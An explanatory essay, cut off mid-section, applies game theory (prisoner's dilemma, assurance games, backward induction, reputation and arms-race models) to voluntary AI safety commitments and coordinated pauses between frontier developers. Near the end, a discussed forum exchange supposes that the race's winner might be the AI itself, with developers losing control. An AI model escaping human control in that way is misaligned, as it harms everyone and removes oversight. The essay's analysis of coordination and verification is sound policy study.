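# How Doubts About Future Compliance Undermine Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

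## What has been promised, and what makes a promise credible

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies or governments to take a precaution or refrain from something risky, where no court or regulator enforces the promise when it is made. Companies have promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft, let outsiders inspect their safety work and, more recently, slow down. Many of these promises require a sacrifice now for a later benefit, which often depends on what others do in the meantime. A company that expects its rivals to break their promises next year has less reason to keep its own this year, and perhaps no reason to make any.

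Suppose a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, is ready to train its next model. Its rivals ask it to wait six months and promise to hold back their own models next year in return. If it agrees, it gives up revenue and perhaps its lead first, and its rivals will already have what they wanted when their turn comes to wait. The developer therefore has to judge now what its rivals will want to do in a year, when the technology, the competition and possibly the people in charge will have changed.

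Half of this bargain took place in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next Claude model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and shifted more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend). Anthropic wants other AI companies to do the same (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", and Anthropic did not make them conditional on anything in return.

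Five months earlier, in June, the company had warned that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). It said a real pause would need several companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). Stopping at the same time removes part of the difficulty, since no company has to stop first. But a pause lasts for months, so each company still has to believe that the others will remain paused months later.

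### Who makes the promise

The simplest voluntary commitment is one company's own policy. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic committed on its own to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company, as Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An older example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), which lists the safeguards it requires or recommends as its models grow more capable. A company can start or end such a policy without anyone else's agreement.

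Companies also make pledges jointly. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Fifteen companies had made earlier pledges to the Biden White House in 2023. A joint pledge can be a set of separate promises, each of which holds whatever the other signatories do, or an exchange in which each company holds back because the others do. In an exchange, one company's departure gives the rest a reason to leave.

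Finally, governments make non-binding accords with one another, such as the declarations they sign at AI summits. In September 2026 the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in the November essay. A government can turn a company's promise into law, but nobody can do the same for a promise between governments. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes in an analysis of coordination failures, no global authority can enforce coordinated AI governance.

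### What "credible" means

The word "commitment" has a looser meaning in AI policy than in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter meaning, in which actors commit themselves by making it impossible or significantly costly to back out. A press release alone does not meet that standard. A commitment is credible when others believe the actors will follow through.

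A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep, either because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes or because breaking it will harm the promiser. Some safety promises meet the first condition easily. For example, a company that promises to protect its model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) from thieves would want to protect them anyway. But a company that promises to withhold a finished model may want to release it if a competitor is selling a similar one, so that promise is credible only if breaking it would harm the company.

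That cost need not be a fine, since a company that drops a responsible practice also risks losing staff. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits had done so, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of hiring, and it concerns practices that recruits can see and care about.

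A promise's credibility depends on more than the will to keep it. Hammond and colleagues point out that others may distrust an actor because of its incentives or its incompetence, so a company can make a security pledge sincerely and still be unlikely to fulfil it. They also observe that an actor able to make credible promises may be able to make credible threats as well. A bargain over restraint involves both, because "we will hold back if you do" implies "we will resume if you don't", and a rival has to believe both the promise and the threat.

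Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, for one's own advantage. A company can fail to do what others expected without defecting. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols". Carrying on with additional protocols would not have broken this commitment, although a rival that had been counting on a pause would have been no better off.

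Verification means checking whether a party has done what it promised. One way to do this is through embedded evaluators, the outside reviewers in Anthropic's September commitment. Amodei calls them the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and cites the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. AI is hard to check, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists some of the reasons: developers can copy and modify model weights, training runs can be covert, and research takes place across many institutions. It may also be unclear until after development which capabilities count as dangerous. Better inspectors would not solve this last problem, because they need a promise definite enough to check.

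A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form of an if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. In the primer's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract this advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

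These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can sign the same text. Those who expect the capability soon get safeguards soon, while those who expect it never to arrive agree to little more than some tests. But this also means that a developer gives up little when it signs and much more when the promise applies, because by then it has a powerful new model and a reason to sell it. The test results can also be disputed, since a model that seems to lack a capability may display it under different prompts or after further training, and one that seems to have it may only have memorised similar tasks.

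### Two games that look alike

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An agreement with this property can hold without a court because keeping to it is in each party's own interest. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, though, and two small games show why that matters.

In both, companies A and B each decide once whether to hold back a model or press ahead with it, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show only the order in which each company prefers the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

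The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A presses ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets its best outcome by pressing ahead and only its second best by holding back. If B presses ahead, A is still better off pressing ahead, because holding back would give it its worst outcome. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to press ahead. Each then gets a payoff of 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both held back.

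The second is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A presses ahead** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each company now ranks joint restraint first and getting ahead alone second, perhaps because it fears what a hurried model might do. A wants to hold back if B holds back, but it wants to press ahead if B presses ahead, because holding back alone is still the worst outcome. So there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both press ahead. Which one they reach depends on what each company expects the other to do.

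Doubt therefore has no effect in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, because A presses ahead even if it is certain that B will hold back. A will cooperate only if the payoffs change, say through a penalty large enough to make getting ahead alone worse than joint restraint, or if the game is repeated so that current choices affect later ones. In the assurance game, by contrast, doubt alone can prevent cooperation, and trustworthy information is enough to secure it.

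The developer that waits six months has already held back when its rivals' turn comes. If the rivals have the preferences in the first table, they do better by pressing ahead, so their promise is credible only to the extent that something else holds them to it. If they have the preferences in the second table, they would rather keep their word. The developer's problem is that it can't tell which table describes them.

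Researchers don't agree on which payoff table describes AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that, on its assumptions, the only equilibrium of a single round is for everyone to accelerate, even though coordinated restraint would be better for all, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the prisoner's dilemma fits the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. It argues that racing raises various risks and makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in a country's own interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of profit-seeking firms, finds that there can be one equilibrium in which firms pace themselves and another in which they race, a pattern closer to the assurance game.

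Some of this disagreement is about how likely a disaster is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. In each round, a player earns 2.4 by being unsafe against a safe opponent, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe, and 0.6 by being safe against an unsafe opponent. With these payoffs, the players are in a game called Deadlock, which differs from both games above. Each player prefers that both be unsafe rather than both be safe, so they have no reason to agree to restraint.

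The unsafe choice scores higher in every round, but the risk that builds up over the race can make both players better off agreeing to be safe. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each over the whole race. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk doesn't wipe out their winnings. The two totals are equal when the chance of ruin is 9/68, or about 13 percent, and above that figure both players would gain from an agreement. Two companies in the same race could therefore disagree about whether there is anything to negotiate if one puts the chance of ruin at 5 percent and the other at 30 percent.

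### Three doubts

People who say "We can't trust them to keep it" may mean that a rival is cheating now, that it will cheat later, or that their own side will change its mind. These claims call for different evidence, but people often confuse them.

Whether a rival is cheating now is a question of fact, and the evidence comes from audits, incident reports, employees who speak up, and on-site inspectors. Amodei's September plan would place evaluators inside companies to check whether they keep to their safety practices and commitments, and to examine the training process as well as finished models. These checks can establish what a company did where the inspectors looked. A breach they find is strong evidence, though it may show incompetence rather than bad faith. A clean report is weaker evidence, because inspectors in one building would miss a secret training run in another.

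Inspection cannot settle whether a rival will break its promise later, because the breach has not happened yet. It can still help indirectly, because a rival gains less from cheating that others will soon discover. A company with a spotless record may be honest, or it may not yet have been seriously tempted. Useful evidence concerns the rival's incentives when the promise falls due: what it would gain by breaking the promise, what it would lose, and how quickly others could notice and respond. Past conduct helps to the extent that keeping the promise required a sacrifice at the time. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that the company will accept the losses from a six-week wait. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei has said the delay could continue if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January,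 and a longer delay would be stronger evidence.

Doubts about whether successors will keep a promise can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. A chief executive may make a sincere promise but have no power to bind the next chief executive, a new board or new owners. A president has even less control over the next administration. The White House described the 2023 pledges as "an important bridge to government action" on a page that is now archived, with a notice that the website is no longer updated.

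The rules for changing a policy can show how easy it would be to reverse: who can amend it, how much notice they must give, and whether anyone outside the company has to consent. Past changes to the policy are also evidence of this, but neither the rules nor the history can show whether anybody will want a reversal. In the November essay, Amodei calls Anthropic's latest measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", which leaves a successor fairly free to change them for now. Rivals can see this too, and a company whose own staff expect the next leadership to drop a promise will have trouble persuading anyone else to rely on it.

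## Why a known last round can end cooperation in the first

The developer that waits six months has to guess what its rivals will want next year. It can do this by backward induction, working out what each party will do at the last step of the agreement, then at the step before, and so on back to the present. If a prisoner's dilemma repeats a known number of times, such as ten, backward induction implies that two companies will not cooperate in any round, even though both would gain from cooperating in all of them.

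### Ten rounds, worked backwards

Suppose companies A and B play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, and see the result of each round before the next begins. The payoffs are now amounts that each company adds up over the whole game, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A presses ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward of joint cooperation (3), P for the penalty when both defect (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" (0). Wang and Lin (2019) use the same four numbers in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*.

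Nothing follows round ten, so it is no different from a single prisoner's dilemma: both companies press ahead, and each gets 1.

In round nine, A might hold back if this would persuade B to hold back in round ten. But B will press ahead in round ten whatever A does now, so A has nothing to gain from restraint. Counting the 1 point it will get in round ten, A gets 6 points by pressing ahead or 4 by holding back if B holds back, and 2 or 1 if B presses ahead. A therefore presses ahead in round nine too, and so does B. The same reasoning then applies to round eight, and to every round back to the first. Each company finishes with 10 points, whereas ten rounds of mutual restraint would have given each 30.

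A longer game doesn't help, since over a hundred rounds the players would earn 100 points each instead of the 300 they could earn by cooperating. A promise before round one doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the payoffs in round ten. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, call the outcome "clearly and dramatically inefficient".

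The proof depends on strong assumptions. Both companies must know which round is the last. Their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Finally, the last round must have only one equilibrium, since otherwise the companies' choices in round ten could depend on what happened in round nine.

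### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten gave theorists a reason to distrust this reasoning even where its assumptions seem to hold. In his example, circulated in 1974 and published in 1978, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one in each of its markets. If a competitor enters, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. It seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest.

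The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* works through a version with 20 markets. In the last market, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares. A price war in the 19th would gain it nothing, because the last competitor already knows that the chain will share. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, accepted the logic but did not expect well-informed people to follow it. He wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning, and thought that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality. If the chain's threat is empty in the last market, a company's threat to answer a breach by resuming training is also empty in the last month of a pause, but it is much less obvious that the threat is empty in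 the first month.

Part of the trouble is that an unexpected move can undermine the proof's assumptions. Suppose A holds back in round one of the ten-round game. According to the proof, a rational player never does this, so B now has evidence that A is not the player the proof describes. B may wonder whether A will hold back again, and that doubt removes the common knowledge that all the later steps depend on.

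Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should assign a probability to every later choice and reason backwards from those probabilities. This can change the result even in round nine. If A is holding back in that round, B gives up 2 points by doing the same. But suppose A might reward B's restraint by holding back again in round ten, and would otherwise press ahead. If A does reward it, B can press ahead in round ten and collect 5 points instead of 1. B therefore expects to gain by holding back in round nine if it thinks the chance of that reward is above one half. Kamiński (2017) writes that such examples, together with experimental evidence, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games.

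### A small chance that the other side is committed

Kreps and colleagues showed that fully rational players can cooperate for most of a long game if one has a small doubt about the other. Suppose B thinks A may be following tit-for-tat, a rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, but A is actually just maximising its own payoff. If A defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, B learns that A isn't following the rule. The original induction then applies, and both defect until the end.

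This gives A a reason to imitate tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain for the reputation to be worth more than one successful betrayal. B may well suspect that A is pretending, but B also does better by cooperating. The number of rounds in which either side defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on B's initial doubt and does not grow with the length of the game.

With the payoffs used here, their formula guarantees that A will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, where q is the probability B currently assigns to A being committed. That threshold is 62 rounds if q is 10 percent and 602 if q is 1 percent, so a thousand-round game would still have many rounds of cooperation. In a ten-round game, the guarantee covers even the first round only if q is above 75 percent. Kreps and colleagues describe their bounds as loose, so cooperation may last longer than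 the formula requires, but the theorem is much less reassuring for a short agreement than for a long one. If a round is one generation of frontier models, a pause may last only a few rounds.

Even a very slight doubt can sustain cooperation. In one variant, A is not committed to tit-for-tat, B knows this, and A knows that B knows it, but B is unsure whether A knows that B knows. Cooperation until near the end is still rational, because each side gains by acting as if A were committed.

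Another variant better fits AI companies that don't know what their rivals want. Each player allows a small chance that the other prefers joint cooperation to getting ahead alone, as in the assurance game. Long cooperation is then one possible equilibrium, but it arises only if each side expects it. If everyone knows for certain that one player would rather get ahead, however, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round, no matter how uncertain the other's motives are. In this model, a company's good reputation therefore can't sustain cooperation if its rival is known to prefer getting ahead.

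### A last round that can go two ways

In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, both companies will press ahead whatever happened earlier, so neither can use that round to reward or punish the other. Changing the final rounds can restore cooperation even when both companies know which round is last. Suppose rounds one to eight are as before, but the last two are assurance games, each worth 4 to a company if both hold back and 2 if both press ahead.

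The companies can agree to hold back in the last two rounds if nobody has cheated, and to press ahead in both if somebody has. Each of these plans is an equilibrium. A company that cheats in round eight gains 2 points by getting 5 instead of 3, but then loses 2 in each of the last two rounds, so it ends up 2 points worse off. It would lose even more by cheating earlier. Cooperation can therefore last through all ten rounds.

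Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem. If the game is long enough, players can achieve almost any possible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. They can do this in a "perfect" equilibrium, in which every threat would still be worth carrying out when the time came. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that each player do better in one equilibrium of the single round than in another. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition because its single round has only one equilibrium.

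Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains why the method works. Near the end, the other players can threaten to finish with a fixed number of rounds of the equilibrium that a cheat likes least. Because that number doesn't grow with the length of the game, these rounds barely affect the average payoff in a long game. Smith also shows that the method can work when only one player has two equilibrium payoffs at first, provided that the others can use this player's behaviour to discipline a second player, then a third. In his three-player example, the second player can be disciplined this way only in games of at least five rounds, and the third only in games of at least 19. A player who can't be reached through such a chain gets the same payoff as in a single round, however long the game.

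Carrying out a threat of this kind also hurts the company that made it. After a breach in round eight, both companies would do better to forgive it and collect their 4s in the last two rounds. If they can talk to each other, they may do so, and a company that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating. The method also requires that something of value remain after the last temptation to cheat. Companies that still depend on one another after a pause, for example for warnings about security flaws, have something to withhold, but they have nothing to withhold if the pause ends with one company permanently ahead.

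Benoît and Krishna (*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, 1998) bring these results together by treating any repeated game as a finite series of rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can survive if the end-game contains a severe enough threat. They also consider players who ignore small gains. If both companies plan to hold back for all ten rounds, one that defects only in the last gets 32 points instead of 30. If a company would not break its word for 2 points, the induction cannot start. But in AI, the gain from defecting in the last round might be far larger.

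### When nobody knows the last round

If there may always be another round, the proof has no certain last round to start from. Cooperation then depends on the continuation weight, w, which is how much the next round counts relative to this one. A company that values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a 90 percent chance that the game will continue until then, has a weight of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Experimenters can create such a game by letting chance decide whether there is another round, as Dal Bó did in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*.

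Suppose both companies hold back until somebody defects, and then both press ahead forever. If nobody defects, each company's payoffs are worth

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A company that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

Holding back is at least as good when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, and so

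w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The threat is credible in the game-theoretic sense, because once both companies expect permanent defection neither gains by holding back alone. A larger prize for defecting raises the threshold. If companies are perfectly patient, so that only the chance of another round matters, the threshold also implies a minimum average length for the game:

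| Prize for defecting alone (T) | Lowest weight that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 49.5 |

So the company in the example, with its weight of about 0.86, would keep the agreement if the prize were 5 or 10 and break it if the prize were 20. (Textbook versions of the game usually rule out prizes above 6 here, because the players could then do better by taking turns to defect. The bargain in which one developer waits this year and its rivals wait next year is a form of turn-taking, and it needs just as much trust.)

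These are also the most favourable thresholds, because permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available in this game. If the companies retaliated for one round and then forgave, a company that cheated would gain 2 now and lose 2 in the next round, even with the smallest prize in the table, so the agreement would hold only if the next round counted as much as this one.

Companies may know only roughly when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studies players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even if these deadlines are so closely related that the players are arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the end.

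Cooperation can also unravel in a game with no fixed last round. Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper gives an example in which the continuation weight starts high and falls towards 0.5. Each player gets 2 from joint cooperation, 0 from joint defection, and −3 from cooperating alone. If defecting alone yields 5, cooperation needs a weight of at least 0.6. The players can foresee a point after which the weight will always be below 0.6. Nobody will cooperate after that point, so by backward induction nobody cooperates in the first round either. If defecting alone yields 4, the threshold is 0.5. The weight always stays above this, so cooperation can survive if the players are patient enough at the start.

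The two cases have the same timetable and differ only in the prize. This matters for AI because companies could expect the race to end without knowing when. An agreement among them could still unravel if they foresaw a time when the prize for defecting would outweigh everything they could lose.

### Does the AI race have a last round?

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, makes this argument directly. Its author accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be very dangerous. But the author argues that calls for a coordinated pause assume the game will continue, so that fear of future losses can keep everyone to the agreement. The author thinks the race will end once somebody's AI reaches a level at which its lead reinforces itself and the others stop trying to catch up. Since all parties can foresee this, cooperation fails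 in the last round and then in each earlier one, so each party has to defect today.

A footnote in the post wrongly states that cooperation requires a positive probability that the game will continue forever. A game with a 10 percent chance of stopping after each round is certain to stop eventually, and has only about a 0.5 percent chance of continuing for another 50 rounds. But perfectly patient players have a continuation weight of 0.9, which is enough to sustain cooperation even with a prize of 20.

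The footnote also contains a better point, that one party would deliberately bring about this ending and collect the prize. Nobody could then retaliate against a cheat who succeeded, so the threat of retaliation deters cheating only to the extent that an attempt might fail.

How much it deters depends on the chance of gaining a decisive lead and on the lead's value. With a continuation weight of 0.9 and the original payoffs, permanent joint restraint is worth 30. A company that defects and fails to gain the lead gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 14 in all. If it has a 10 percent chance of gaining the lead, defecting is worthwhile only if the lead is worth more than 174, nearly six times as much as permanent restraint. At a 50 percent chance, the lead only has to be worth more than 46. So a decisive lead can destroy an agreement, but it doesn't make every agreement impossible. The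 author reaches the stronger conclusion by assuming that the lead's value would be "astronomically large".

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* next argues that a company could cross the decisive threshold in AI before its rivals knew, whereas everyone would notice the use of a nuclear weapon within minutes. Until then, the company's research could look like ordinary or safety work. The author claims that no monitoring scheme, however detailed, could tell compliance from cheating in time and with enough confidence.

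The author relies for this on a companion essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, which is about a different problem. It argues that years without a catastrophe fit an optimist's theory of AI as well as a pessimist's, so they can't show which theory is right. By contrast, whether a rival is running a large training job is an ordinary fact about the present, and the job uses chips, electricity and staff. Inspectors may still miss it, but the essay does not show that they must.

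A commenter similarly objects that a ban on very advanced chip factories or giant data centres would be simple to verify, if painful. The author agrees that such limits are much easier to check than software, but replies that the decisive threshold is capability rather than computing power, and a company might reach it with fewer chips by using a better method. This is a serious problem for any agreement that counts chips, and it gets worse the more that better methods can replace them. Even a good inspection regime has to find a breach soon enough for the others to respond, and the time they have may shrink as AI improves.

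The author then argues that pausing is irrational even if the game continues and inspectors can verify compliance. Since nobody can reliably estimate how likely a rival is to cheat or succeed, the author says a government should use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the outcome a government gets and the best it could have got with hindsight. A government that pauses might see a rival take everything. The author treats the sanctions or military strikes it might suffer if caught defecting as a much smaller loss, so the rule favors defecting, though the author concedes in a footnote that nuclear war could change this.

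The same commenter replies that the winner of the race might be the AI itself, in which case the country or company that built it loses along with everyone else. This possibility removes the advantage that defecting had under the author's own rule, because a government that raced and lost control could have done far better by pausing, so its largest regret is enormous too. If unknown probabilities mean that nobody can rule out a rival's success, nobody can rule out this disaster either. The author accepts that the prize would then be "a lottery rather than a clear reward".

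Some invented values illustrate how much the decision to defect depends on that lottery. Suppose the chance of reaching a decisive lead is still 10 percent and a lead under control has a value of 1,000. If losing control has a value of −1,000, defecting stops being worthwhile when the chance of losing control is above about 41 percent. If losing control has a value of −10,000, that threshold falls to about 7.5 percent. A government that expects to rule the world safely and one that fears extinction can therefore accept the same game theory and reach opposite decisions.

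The commenter also thinks that the danger would fall during a pause, as researchers learned how to control more capable systems. That is the purpose of a pause, but it would make cheating tempting again. The commenter acknowledges this and describes coordination towards the end of a pause as an important problem in its own right. Developers can foresee that later temptation without the whole agreement collapsing. A developer that would probably lose control of a superintelligent system today gains nothing by building one now, even if it is sure that others will cheat in five years. It may still want a head start, and so stockpile chips or train models as close to the limit as it can.

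The reply cannot ensure that developers agree about the danger. The author still worries that a pause would favour the most reckless parties, because those most willing to cheat are probably the least concerned with safety. The risk of losing control does not deter a developer that considers its own methods safe, even if everyone else thinks it should. A developer that would much rather hold back may also race because it believes a rival does not fear losing control, whether or not such a rival exists.

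## How doubt alone can end an agreement that everyone prefers

A developer that misjudges its rivals' motives may break an agreement it would rather keep because it expects them to break it. If enough developers do this, the agreement fails because they expected it to fail. Unlike a collapse through backward induction, this can happen without a last round and even when no developer is tempted to cheat a trustworthy partner.

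### How much trust an agreement needs

Suppose several companies agree to hold back their models, and each of them likes this outcome best. Every company faces the same payoffs:

| | All the others keep the agreement | At least one other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep it** | 4 | 0 |
| **Break it** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that all the others keep the agreement. Keeping it is worth 4p on average, and breaking it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Keeping it is worthwhile only if 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least two thirds. A company that sees only a 60 percent chance that all the others will keep the agreement will therefore break it, even though it would most prefer that everyone keep it.

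The threshold depends on how much the company loses from each of two possible mistakes. If it trusts wrongly, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2 points. If it is wrongly suspicious, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1 point. The trust it needs is the first loss divided by the sum of the two losses, or 2/3.

Suspicion is harder to overcome in a larger group. If a company needs about a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will comply, and it has five rivals who decide independently, it must think each is about 92 percent likely to comply, because 0.92 to the fifth power is about two thirds. With ten rivals, the figure is 96 percent. A company that thinks each of five rivals is 90 percent likely to comply sees only a 59 percent chance that all of them will, so it breaks the agreement. If the agreement could survive one defector without harm to the rest, about 77 percent for each of the five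 would be enough.

Bank runs have the same structure. In a 1983 model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, depositors who don't need their money yet are happy to leave it in the bank unless they expect others to withdraw. Then they rush to withdraw too, because the last in line may get nothing. Deposit insurance can prevent the run by protecting depositors who wait, but an AI company that waits has no such insurance against losing its lead.

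### How a rare hostile rival spoils trust

A very small doubt can start a collapse. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, which can include political and moral costs, but not the other's. Nearly every government would prefer that neither side arm. A few have such low costs that they will arm whatever the other does.

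As an invented example, suppose a government loses 10 if it is unarmed and its rival arms, and gains 0.08, before costs, if it arms alone. Its cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Only the 1 percent of governments with costs below 0.08 are hostile. But a government with a cost of 0.15 will now arm too, because it faces a 1 percent chance of losing 10 if it doesn't. Including such governments, 2.2 percent will arm. That higher risk leads governments with slightly higher costs to arm as well, and the share rises to 3.8 percent, then 5.7, then 8.0, until every government arms by the fourteenth step.

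The governments reason through all these steps before anyone has built anything. In the only equilibrium, both are certain to arm, even though each knows that the other is almost certainly not hostile.

According to Baliga and Sjöström, the fear spreads to every government, however rare the hostile ones are, if F(c) × d ≥ c at every possible cost c. Here F(c) is the share of governments whose cost of arming is c or less, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. In the example, F(c) is c/8 and d is 10, so the condition holds.

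Arming does not spread to everyone if governments with low costs are scarce enough. Suppose F(c) is (c/8)² instead, and the gain from arming alone rises to 0.8, which keeps the hostile share at 1 percent. The share that will arm then stops growing at about 1.3 percent. Both sides can remain at peace, although mutual arming is still an equilibrium. So the number of hostile parties can matter less than how many others are close to arming. By the same logic, one reckless AI developer would do limited damage to an agreement among developers who strongly prefer restraint, but a great deal of damage if they only slightly prefer it.

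The fear also has to be mutual. If both governments know that one of them prefers peace, the fear cannot start to spread. A company may therefore benefit from making its own motives clear, even if its rivals don't reveal theirs.

### Partners who can leave

The governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model decide only once, whereas companies in a pause would repeatedly decide whether to remain in it. In *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, Chassang (2010) models two partners who choose in each period whether to stay or exit. If either partner exits, the partnership ends for good. Conditions change between periods, and each partner observes them with a small error. The model first appeared in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (Chassang, 2007).

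A partner may see that conditions are good enough to continue and still wonder whether the other has seen the same thing, or whether the other is wondering about it too. These doubts can end cooperation even when both partners' observations are almost perfectly accurate. One partner would rarely quit by mistake while the other continued, but the possibility is enough to make both leave early.

Chassang finds that when conditions barely change, cooperation requires its future value to exceed the temptation to cheat plus the loss from staying while the partner leaves. The usual condition for cooperation in a repeated game includes the temptation but leaves out the loss.

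In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where any defection ended cooperation for good, a continuation weight (w) of 0.5 was enough to sustain cooperation. At that weight, the future value of cooperation, 2w/(1 − w), equals the temptation to defect, which is 2. Chassang's test adds to the temptation the loss from showing restraint alone rather than defecting jointly. That loss is 1, which raises the threshold to 0.6. If a company that shows restraint alone gets −10 instead of 0, the loss is 11 and the threshold is about 0.87. A company with a weight of 0.86 would then leave an agreement that it would have kept if it were sure of its partner.

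Doubt can end cooperation even among companies that face a prisoner's dilemma in each round. The threat of retaliation makes restraint worthwhile as long as the other side is restrained, which turns the repeated game into something like an assurance game. A company that doubts the other side will stay restrained therefore has less reason to stay restrained itself.

Chassang also finds that, under common assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, wealth makes cooperation harder if partners don't fear being stranded. When they do fear it and the possible loss is large enough, wealth makes cooperation easier, because the poor avoid projects that depend on a partner if they can't afford to be let down. By analogy, a developer that would run out of money after six months of waiting alone needs more trust in its rivals than one with a profitable search engine.

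A good reputation may not make up for doubts about future compliance. Kreps and colleagues showed that reputation can sustain cooperation for most of a long game. But *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends permanently, reputation can be useless, even to a patient player whose every action is visible. The paper also identifies conditions under which reputation keeps its full value.

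### What reassurance can repair

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which unenforceable messages prevent most arms races. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to disarm, whatever it plans to do itself, so a hostile government seems to have as much reason to promise peace as a peaceful one.

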